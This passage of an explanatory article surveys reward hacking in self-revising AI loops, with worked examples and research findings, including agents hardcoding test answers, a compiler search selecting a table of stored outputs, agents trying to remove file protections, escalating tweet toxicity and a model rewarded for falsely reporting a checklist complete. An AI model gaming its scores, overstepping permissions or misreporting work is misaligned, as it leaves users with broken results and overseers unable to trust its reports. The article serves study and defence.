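# Reward hacking in self-revising AI systems, and when to give constraint violations their own feedback

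## How a revision loop works and what its reward leaves out

Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score's designers wanted it to measure. It is an old problem in machine learning, but it matters more now because many AI systems revise themselves: they change their own answers, instructions, code or internal parameters, score the result, and build the next change on whatever scored well. Such systems speed up software, search for mathematical constructions and rewrite the agents that do AI research. Their designers nearly always want something the score leaves out, such as a faster program that still gives the right answers, or an agent that finishes its task without opening a file it had no permission to open. Designers can improve the score, or they can check the omitted conditions separately and give the system feedback about those alone. The choice depends a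 good deal on how the system revises itself.

### One turn of the loop

In a revision loop, a model or agent called the reviser proposes a change, a scorer rates it, and the system keeps or builds on the result before the cycle repeats. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for loops in which the modified system takes part in the next cycle, so that one change affects how later changes are made. Many revision loops don't meet this definition, but reward hacking can also occur in them.

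*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one of the simplest loops. A language model writes a draft, criticises it, and then rewrites it with all the earlier drafts and criticisms in its prompt. The loop runs for at most four rounds. On one task, making programs run faster, the share of programs sped up rose from 22.0% for first drafts to 27.0% after one revision and 28.8% after three, averaged over three models.

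Self-Refine outputs its last draft, but larger loops usually select which revisions to keep. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², whose reviser rewrites the code of an AI research agent. Each rewritten agent works through a set of research tasks on a fixed budget. The loop averages the agent's results on data the agent never saw, and adopts the rewrite only if the average beats the best so far. In eight days the reviser proposed 99 rewrites. The loop adopted seven, and the best average rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

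A loop can also use other rules to select which version to revise. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them for coding agents: always continuing from the newest version, following a single chain while keeping the best version so far, and growing a tree of versions and branching from the most promising. *GEPA* (2025) describes a prompt-revision loop that samples from the versions that do best on at least one task, because always picking the overall best can leave the search stuck.

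In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) divide a round into generation, selection and commitment, and point out that this scheme does not assume that accepted changes are improvements. An accepted change is only one that did well under whatever rule was in force.

### What a loop can revise, and who keeps score

A revision loop may change an answer (such as an essay or a program), a prompt, the code around a model, or the model's weights, which are the parameters that training adjusts. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) illustrates prompt revision with an agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent identifies the habit, proposes new wording for its own instructions, tests the wording on separate coding tasks and keeps it if it passes. The code around a model, which engineers call its harness,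 controls search, memory and checking. AIDE² rewrites this layer.

Reinforcement learning revises a model's weights to make behaviour that earned a high reward more likely, even if nobody wanted that behaviour. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes agents that were given a bug to repair and instead obtained the published fix and built a patch from it. Such a patch can pass the tests, and training can then reinforce the copying.

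How long a change lasts depends on what is changed. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, observe that a revised answer is gone when the episode ends, whereas changes to the harness accumulate and changes to the weights stay in the model. Gong and colleagues illustrate the danger with two hypothetical coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses the workaround once. The other stores it as a reusable skill, earns a high task score and applies it in later work, and a model trained on that work may learn the workaround too.

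A program can score the candidates. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, uses a fixed piece of code to run each candidate and return a number, such as the density of a packing. AlphaEvolve then builds the next generation from the higher-scoring candidates. A person or a model can also do the scoring, and the model can be a separate one or the reviser itself.

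*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes what each of these scorers leaves out. A reward model that learns from people's ratings reduces many considerations to one number, and a reviser can raise that number with incidental traits such as an authoritative tone. An AI judge adds blind spots of its own. A program that checks final answers does not evaluate how the reviser reached them.

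Self-scoring fails where the reviser cannot recognise its own mistakes. In Self-Refine, ChatGPT's feedback on its own maths solutions was "everything looks good" 94% of the time, and its accuracy went from 74.8% to 75.0%. When an outside source flagged wrong answers, the gain was more than five points. Chen and colleagues see the same pattern across the 1,250 papers they collected, with self-improvement strongest under formal proof checkers and weakest under unaided self-assessment. Even a proof checker checks only the statement it is given.

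### What designers want and what the score records

The visible reward is the score the reviser can see and works to raise. An intended constraint is a condition the designers want every revision to meet, whether or not the visible reward measures it. Writing a constraint down does not add it to the score. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) sets up a test environment in which an agent edits a prediction program, runs a fixed scorer, logs the attempt and repeats until time runs out. The correct answers to the public test are in a file the agent can open. The instructions forbid using them except through the scorer, but the score measures only how well the predictions match those answers.

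Reward hacking here means raising the visible reward without achieving, or while harming, what the designers meant it to measure. When this happens as a model revises its outputs or actions in use, with no change to its weights, researchers call it in-context reward hacking. Specification gaming, roughly as Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming*, means satisfying an objective as written while defeating its purpose. Reward hacking and specification gaming overlap so much that many writers use the terms interchangeably, but "specification" fits better when the objective is a written instruction rather than a number.

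In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe the classic case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning. Most people think the goal of the game is to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that points would be a good enough stand-in for that goal. The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing each pass to hit them just as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way down the track, but still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

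Economists have a name for this, which Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, borrow: Goodhart's law, the principle that a metric stops being a good metric once people use it as a target. (The law has several variants, which differ in why the metric fails.)

A system can meet these definitions without any intent to cheat. Zhao and colleagues examined a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written it under continuous human supervision. Its developers used a standard suite of over 900 C programs to guide their work, and the compiler passed every test. But it also accepted faulty programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The suite contained only valid programs, so nothing in the development process had encouraged catching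 errors.

Designers easily overlook conditions like that one. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. A fuller specification would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face and the red block to line up with the blue one.

For some tasks, designers cannot list every possible accident in advance. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box. The designers can penalise broken vases, but the robot might instead short out a socket or damage a wall. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the designers really want something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment." More capable models have not removed this difficulty. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and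 colleagues (2026) gathered 26 cases of surprising AI behaviour from researchers' own accounts, and argue that today's large models can make the old failures worse.

### A program that has to run faster

Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a program. The visible reward is the program's measured speed on a few visible tests, which also check its output against the right answers. The intended constraint is that the program stay correct on every input.

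In Self-Refine, Madaan and colleagues use a tiny program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to N in a loop. Suppose the visible tests are N = 10, N = 1,000 and N = 1,000,000. A legitimate revision replaces the loop with the formula N(N + 1)/2, which is the change their model makes after criticising the original as brute force. A reward-hacking revision stores the three expected answers, returns the matching one, and returns 0 for any other N.

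| Version | Work at N = 1,000,000 | Visible tests | Answer at N = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original loop | about a million additions | passes all three | 28 |
| Formula | one addition, one multiplication, one division | passes all three | 28 |
| Stored answers | one lookup | passes all three | 0 |

In symbols, let $V$ be the set of visible tests, $T(p,x)$ the time program $p$ takes on input $x$, and $p_0$ the original program. One natural reward is the average speed-up,

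$$R(p) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x \in V} \frac{T(p_0,x)}{T(p,x)},$$

with $R(p) = 0$ if any visible answer is wrong. The intended constraint is that $p(x)$ equal the correct answer for every possible input $x$. But $R$ depends only on what the program does on the three members of $V$. Its behaviour at N = 7 could be anything at all and $R$ would not move. If the formula and the lookup take about equally long, chance variation in the timings decides which one the loop keeps.

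The formula in the honest revision also breaks the constraint if negative numbers count as inputs. At N = −2, the original returns 0 because there is nothing to add up, while the formula gives 1. Someone has to decide what "every input" covers before anyone can check the constraint.

Computing a sum honestly is no harder than cheating, but on more complex programs cheating may be a much easier way to score. Zhao and colleagues found an example when OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a C compiler. One version in the search was a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of a hidden set. The search instead selected a later version containing a 2,900-line table of ready-made outputs for the visible test programs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

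Those hidden tests are held-out tests, which means the reviser never sees their contents or results. Whether a test is held out depends on the reviser. In AIDE², the research agents have no access to their final grades, but the reviser that rewrites those agents reads the grades before each proposal, so the grades are its visible reward.

### "Worse" and "not allowed"

A low reward marks a revision as worse, for example because the new program is slower than the last one, and the reviser can make up the loss with some other improvement. A violation signal records broken constraints separately from the visible reward. It marks a revision as not allowed, for example because the new program returns 0 at N = 7. If correctness is a constraint, a gain in speed can't make up for that error.

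Folding the two into one number loses the distinction. Say the scorer takes the speed-up and subtracts 10 for each wrong answer on some extra inputs. A correct program that runs 40 times faster than the original scores 40. So does a program that runs 100 times faster and gets six answers wrong. A reviser that receives only the number 40 has no way to tell whether to work on speed or on correctness, and a large enough speed-up pays for any number of errors. (Designers have several ways of combining rewards and violations, and some hold up better than this one.)

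A violation signal needs a detector, which is whatever rule, test, model or person decides that a revision has broken a constraint. The signal becomes violation feedback when it changes what the loop does, by informing the reviser, training it or rejecting its revision. A check that rejects a revision however high its reward is a gate. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a gate in AlphaEvolve when its task is to speed up encryption code. The system scores and ranks candidate programs, but only the correct ones among the top-ranked return to the pool that supplies the next round. Gong and colleagues recommend the same arrangement for security. A scorer that rewards finished tasks but does not account for permission violations may keep favouring unsafe changes, and a check during selection can keep them out.

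But detectors can fail like any other scorer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, mentions programs that got undeserved high scores by returning an unexpected type of value.

A separate violation signal requires someone to build a detector and deal with its mistakes, and a reviser that receives the detector's output can game it as well as the reward. Often there is an easier fix. The boat race mostly needed a better score that rewarded finishing. In the running example, a scorer that drew fresh values of N every round would catch the stored answers through the ordinary tests. But fresh tests can never cover every program that a compiler might meet, and violations of some constraints, such as leaving a protected file alone, may not affect a program's output or speed at all. When does a loop need a violation signal as well as a reward, and when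 is a better reward or a held-out test enough?

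## Why selecting on a score uses up what the score omits

A better reward would usually be enough if small gaps in a score stayed small, but selection enlarges them. Suppose a reviser proposes programs independently of one another, and 1% of its proposals break the intended constraint. Suppose also that every violation outscores every honest proposal, as a table of stored answers can outscore programs that do the work. The loop keeps the highest score, so it ends up with a violation whenever at least one turns up. With n proposals, the chance of that is

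$$1 - 0.99^n,$$

which comes to 1% for one proposal, about 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The reviser has not become any more likely to cheat. Its hundredth proposal is as likely to be honest as its first.

This result depends mostly on the assumption about scores. If violations scored no better than honest proposals on the whole, the winner would be a violation 1% of the time, however many proposals the loop compared. In the speed task, stored answers are much faster than a program that adds up a million numbers, but hardly faster than the formula N(N + 1)/2, so the danger depends partly on whether the reviser can find the formula.

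The risk also depends on how independent the proposals are. If the hundred proposals are really ten ideas, each copied ten times, the loop has only ten independent chances to exploit a loophole, and the risk is back to about 10%. If instead half of all tasks have no loophole the reviser can find, while on the other half 2% of its proposals exploit one, the average rate is still 1%, but the overall risk after a hundred proposals falls to 43%. That figure is the average of zero risk on half the tasks and 87% on the others.

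When a loop builds on earlier winners, its proposals become correlated, which can make violations more likely. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, mention this case in a footnote on evolutionary selection, where the most likely new candidates depend on those selected before. In the speed task, a reviser might first store the answer for N = 1,000,000 and keep the original loop for every other input. That program is correct for every input and scores far better than the original, so the system keeps it. Storing the other two test answers and deleting the loop is now a small edit. If keeping that program raises the violation rate from 1% to 5% per proposal for the last fifty of a hundred proposals, the chance of at least one violation rises to 95%.

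### When a score is hackable

Theorists call the visible reward a proxy, and call whatever the designers actually care about the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising the first could ever lower the second. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average total that a policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

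$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

The speed score is hackable in this sense because it ranks the stored answers above the original program, while the company would prefer the original program.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot doesn't choose its set of rooms at random, because no set scores higher than another while being worth less.

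That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, every day, scores 1 and is worth 1. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten scores 0.9 and is worth 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all randomised policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is because average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two linear functions don't increase in exactly the same direction, there is always some direction in which one rises and the other falls.

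The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions. If the set of policies is finite, however, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The theorem only establishes that such a proxy exists, so a company that wrote a speed score for convenience has no particular reason to think its score is one.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict. It counts pairs of policies that no realistic search would compare, and they note that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking." *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser test, which starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the starting policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, the proxy is hackable if maximising it leaves the true reward lower than the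 starting policy's. This is closer to what most designers fear, but it tests averages, and a loop can improve the average while breaking a constraint in some of its outputs.

### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

Hackability concerns which bad outcomes exist, not how a search reaches them. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a search can do so, all of which can occur in the speed task.

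Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Timings vary by chance, so the program with the best measured time is probably both fast and lucky. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates the effect when true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed. The real share of the winner's measured advantage is the variance of true quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If real speed and timing noise vary equally, half the advantage should vanish when the company times the program again. Under those assumptions, a higher score still means a faster program on average, so the noise exaggerates the gains but doesn't make the program worse.

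Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. Among programs that still add the numbers one at a time, a faster one is usually better written. The highest-scoring programs take almost no time, so their speed doesn't show whether they use the formula or the stored answers. Wang and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of behaviours that receive the same score, and argue that search pushes models towards whichever member is easiest to produce. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this mechanism as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

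In causal Goodhart, someone acts on a correlation and destroys it. Suppose the company notices that its fast programs tend to be short, because a better algorithm often makes code both shorter and faster. It rewards short programs, and the reviser responds by deleting comments and shortening variable names, which doesn't make the programs any faster.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goals or goals created by the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the (possibly apocryphal) story of British authorities in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the money. Here, the company rewards the reviser with a score. The company took for granted that its three visible tests never change, and the reviser exploits this by storing three answers. Codex's table of ready-made compiler outputs is another example.

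These problems need different remedies. Timing the winner again corrects for luck but doesn't expose stored answers, which would be just as fast the second time. Testing with new values of N would expose them but wouldn't address the bonus for short code.

### Conditions that cost something to keep

A condition can also erode without any loophole, because keeping it uses resources. If the formula must handle negative inputs, it needs an extra line to check for them, which takes a little time on every call. No visible test contains a negative number, so deleting the check slightly raises the score.

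Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem to this effect in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a robot's reward includes fewer than L of them. The attributes share limited resources, so past some point more of one means less of another. Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The value of a state is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality because these are easier to measure.

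In an illustrative example, revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. As the system shifts resources towards what it measures, it reaches a point where all four are at 5 and the total is 20. If it continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the total is 14.1, lower than at the start. The reward, which is the sum of revenue and engagement, rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1.

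Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two results about this model. If the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its minimum. The stronger theorem needs a condition on the person's preferences: loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Then, whichever attributes the reward includes, the robot eventually pushes total value below any level one cares to name, provided some omitted attribute can fall far enough. (In the example above, a floor at zero stopped the loss at 14.1.)

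These are strong assumptions, and the one about shared resources matters most for constraints. An agent that leaves a protected file alone gives up nothing if the file would not have raised its score, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a violation in that case. The theorem does apply if the file contains the answers, since reading them would raise the score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find two ways to avoid this. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute at its current value, each gain in reward is a real gain. A gate is meant to do much the same, but only for the constraints somebody thought to include. Alternatively, the designers can keep updating the reward. A reward built from the attributes that currently matter most, relative to the resources they use, is safe near the current state, provided the robot doesn't waste resources. The robot can therefore change the state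 only so far before the designers have to update the reward.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) extends the argument to present-day agents. It starts from five axioms, including limited resources and an evaluation that covers only some aspects of quality, and proves that any optimised agent will put too little effort into the aspects left out. It also proves that the share of quality an evaluation covers falls towards zero as an agent gains tools, because the number of tool combinations grows faster than the evaluation budget. This second result is less of a problem for constraints, because a single rule about file permissions can cover many combinations of tools.

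### Overoptimisation curves

The recommendation example has a shape that recurs throughout this research: true value rises, peaks and falls while the score keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues measured the curve for language models. They needed a way to express how hard a system has optimised, and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities a policy gives to each possible answer before and after optimisation. If $Q(x)$ is the probability of answer $x$ before and $P(x)$ the probability after, then

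$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and grows as the policy concentrates on answers it used to give rarely. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues calculate the divergence for this method as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 3.6 for a hundred answers.

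Human ratings are expensive, so Gao and colleagues let a large reward model stand in for people and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, selected answers with the small models, and checked the results with the large one. For best-of-n the gain in gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each small model. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best choice would be to compare about 150 answers, and it would take about 24 million to wipe out the gain. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta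 \log d)$.

Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so their curves turned down later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Making the policy larger barely moved the peak, though the larger policy had less to gain from optimization. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold reward mainly to extremal Goodhart and warn that their models, from the GPT-3 generation, were too weak to manipulate a proxy actively. The gold reward also came from a model, so the curves don't measure any gap between that model and what people want.

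In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that under best-of-n the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call this the inevitability of reward hacking, which overstates the result, since the true reward may rise throughout.

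The calculation about a hundred proposals fits the rise-and-fall case. In it, everything the reviser might propose is ranked by score, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). The top 1% are violations worth nothing, and every other proposal is worth its rank. The highest-scoring of $n$ randomly drawn proposals is then worth $\frac{n}{n+1} \times 0.99^{\,n+1}$ on average.

| Proposals compared | KL divergence | Chance that the winner is a violation | Average value of the winner |
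|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 500 | 5.2 | 99% | 0.01 |

After a hundred proposals the loop does worse than it would by taking the first thing the reviser wrote.

Gao and colleagues had no clean law for how the curve depends on the amount of training data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one. With M comparisons to learn from and a KL divergence of at most K, the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. Optimising beyond a divergence of about log M therefore gains nothing and risks lowering the true reward. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which supports only twice the divergence and about 41% more gain, so collecting more ratings is a slow way to make strong optimisation safe. The derivation assumes that the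 true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed, but the law also closely fitted experiments with real reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking under best-of-n but doesn't eliminate it.

### Why imperfect scores often work, and when to stop

Most systems that optimise an imperfect score do not collapse, and in some, progress toward the goal rises with the score. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) tunes the code around an agent in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, where the environment checks exactly whether the agent finished. The paper argues that its gains therefore did not come from gaming the scorer. However, an exact check of the task does not test conditions outside it.

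Optimising a flawed score can still raise true utility a lot, depending on how the score's errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy as true utility plus an error. If both are light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are exponentially rare, and the error is independent of an unbounded utility, then weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the policy it started from, even with a KL divergence from that policy close to zero. For example, suppose one in a million of the starting policy's answers has an error of 10,000. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before adds about 10 to its average score, with a KL divergence of less than 0.01.

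Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which may help explain why training on learned rewards has worked as well as it has. They also think that real errors are probably not independent of utility, so the reassuring theorem may not strictly apply. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that whether over-optimising is useless or harmful depends on the tail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) draws a similar distinction without assuming independence.

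The average speed-up in the running example looks risky by this standard. Replacing a million additions with one lookup could produce an enormous ratio on a single test, which would dominate the average and obscure the other two tests. Capping the ratio would help, since Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. But the formula and the stored answers would then tie at the cap.

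Stopping early is the other obvious defence. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested it in small simulated environments, with proxies made by blending the true reward with a random one. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then dropped as optimisation increased. They explain this by picturing the possible behaviours as a solid with flat faces, through which an optimiser moves in the direction of the proxy. At first the true reward rises too, if its direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's. When the optimiser hits a face, it has to slide along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

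Their stopping rule needs an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards. The optimiser stops once the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behaviour falls below a threshold set by that limit. This prevented every drop in true reward in their experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule is designed for the worst true reward the limit allows. If the real angle is larger than the limit, the rule may not prevent any drops. Khalaf and colleagues give up less by measuring the true reward on a sample of answers and choosing the n at which it peaks, but this only works where someone can measure the true reward.

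Even the best stopping point on average may be too late for a constraint. In the table, the winner's average value is highest at about ten proposals, where one winner in ten is a violation. Stopping there is sensible if a violation is just a worthless result, but unacceptable if the program has to be correct every time. A check that discarded every violation would let the same loop compare a hundred proposals and raise the average to 0.98, though real checks miss some violations.

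## Loops that revise text against a model's judgment

The arithmetic about a hundred proposals applies to a loop that compares many candidates and keeps one. A loop that revises text may write only five or six drafts and keep the last, which leaves little to select from. Its scores can still diverge from quality, because the reviser reads the judge's comments and writes each draft to satisfy them. Three experiments from 2024 measured this in language models whose weights stayed fixed.

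### Essays graded by the model that wrote them

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan et al., 2024) started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a language model, the judge, scored each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score, and suggested improvements. A second copy, the author, rewrote the essay in response. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, counting the original.

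To find out whether the essays really improved, the team hired 23 human graders, all native English speakers with a humanities background. Three graded each version, and no grader saw two versions from the same sequence. The graders used the same rubric as the judge, so any disagreement was only about how well an essay met the criteria.

When GPT-3.5 both revised and judged the essays, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and levelled off, while the human scores stalled and fell in the last round. The exception was grammar and punctuation, which the judge and the human raters agreed kept improving. One would expect agreement there, since a misplaced comma is easier to recognise than a lack of depth.

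One of the published sequences shows how a score can rise this way. The essay is about a student whose choral speaking team doesn't turn up for practice, and it closes with a joke about the team's later success. When the judge asked for deeper reflection, the author added two sentences after the joke, spelling out the lesson about "building trust and inspiring others", and the judge raised the depth score from 7 to 9. In the next round the author returned the essay unchanged, but the judge cut the detail score from 9 to 7, so some of the movement in these scores is noise.

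GPT-3.5 could grade these essays roughly as people did, so an inability to grade doesn't explain the gap. Jane Pan and colleagues tested this with an "offline judge", which was the same model with the same instructions but saw only a single version of an essay, without the earlier drafts and comments. Its scores had no influence on later drafts, and they stayed close to the human scores. The model's grades became inflated only inside the loop.

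The team also varied whether the author and the judge each saw the last round of history or the last three, which gave four combinations and 92 sequences per model. When both saw the same amount, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different amounts, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The total amount of text can't explain this, because a judge with three rounds and an author with one have more to read between them than a pair with one round each, yet of these two pairs only the one with equal histories showed the gap.

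Jane Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of one model are misled by the same shortcuts, and that a shared history makes them more likely to misread the rubric in the same way. The offline judge is evidence against the first half of this explanation, since it was also a copy of the same model and wasn't misled. The second half fits the results better, but it is still unclear why a judge given three rounds of history should be more reliable when the author is given only one. With 23 essays per combination, the experiment could also have missed a real but smaller gap.

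GPT-4 showed less of the problem. As a judge, it still gave higher scores than humans did, but both sets of scores rose in the later rounds. Stronger models may be less prone to this failure, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Tweets that grew more toxic

In *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) looked for harm outside the stated goal. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of the findings. When GPT-4 revised tweets to get more engagement, the tweets became more toxic. A GPT-3.5 agent trying to complete as much of its task as possible attempted to delete protected files.

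Wan and colleagues reran both kinds of task as a baseline for their own remedy. In the tweet task, a model rewrites a tweet over several rounds to make it more engaging, and Google's Perspective API rates the toxicity of each version. Toxicity tended to rise in 55% of runs with GPT-3.5, 69% with Qwen2.5-72B, 76% with GPT-4 and 85% with Llama-3.1-405B. If toxicity changed at random, it would rise in about half of the runs. The GPT-3.5 figure is weak evidence by itself, though the average trend was statistically significant, and the other three figures are stronger evidence.

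GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on tweets but better on essays. A more capable model may judge the goal more accurately and also be better at finding what provokes people. If so, more capability would help with one failure and worsen the other.

Wan and colleagues also had several agents compete, showing each agent the most engaging tweet from the previous round. Toxicity rose in 69% of the GPT-4 runs. They take this as a sign that competition reinforces the harm, but toxicity rose more often, in 76% of runs, when GPT-4 worked alone.

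In the second kind of task, the model revises its actions instead of a text. An agent uses simulated tools and tries another approach when a call fails. Wan and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to delete items from a task list and finds that one is protected. The agent tries to remove the protection so it can delete the item, when it should have skipped that item and continued with the rest.

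Errors seem to make this behaviour more common, at least in weaker models. With no simulated errors, the GPT-3.5 agent did something unsafe in 10% of runs. This rose to 14% when the simulation allowed up to one error per run and 32% with up to two, then dropped to 8% with up to three, possibly because the agent gave up. GPT-4's rate didn't rise with errors, since it tended to stop when it couldn't finish safely. Each percentage appears to come from about 50 runs, and a GPT-4 model judged which runs were unsafe, so the jump to 32% is probably real but the exact shape of the curve is unreliable.

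People usually want an agent to work around errors. If a file isn't where the agent expected, the agent should look elsewhere. But if the agent doesn't have permission to open the file, the error is a constraint, and looking for another way in violates it. A loop that reports both errors only as failures gives the agent little reason to treat them differently.

### A wrong score and a missing one

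The essay judge and the human graders were trying to measure the same thing, and the judge got it wrong. In the tweet task, the engagement score could be perfectly accurate and the tweets could still become more toxic, because toxicity isn't part of the score. Wan and colleagues write the second failure as a pair of conditions,

$$R_h(u,\tau_t) > R_h(u,\tau_1) \quad \text{and} \quad R_s(u,\tau_t) < R_s(u,\tau_1),$$

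where $u$ is the user's instruction, $\tau_t$ is everything the agent has done and observed up to step $t$, and $R_h$ and $R_s$ are people's ratings of helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness goes up from the first step to step $t$ while safety goes down. The essay experiment has no $R_s$. It has a single quality, and the judge's estimate of that quality moves away from its true value. Jane Pan and colleagues draw the same distinction between their own study and the tweet study.

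The two failures need different repairs. For the essays, a judge that read each draft without the history would have removed much of the problem by measuring the same thing more accurately. For the tweets, measuring engagement more accurately would not make the text more civil, so the designers would have to include toxicity in the score or check it separately. The tweet task isn't a perfectly clean case, however, because the engagement score came from a model rather than real readers and may have been inflated too.

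### Trying again after a low score

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) examines a loop in which a model attempts a task, sees its reward, reflects on how to do better and tries again in the same conversation. In one task, a user is about to rely on an expensive training run and asks the model to confirm that everything on a checklist was done beforehand. Some items that were the model's responsibility had not been done. An honest report earns a reward of −1 and a false claim that the list is complete earns 1, although the instructions describe the reward as favouring helpful, harmless and honest behaviour.

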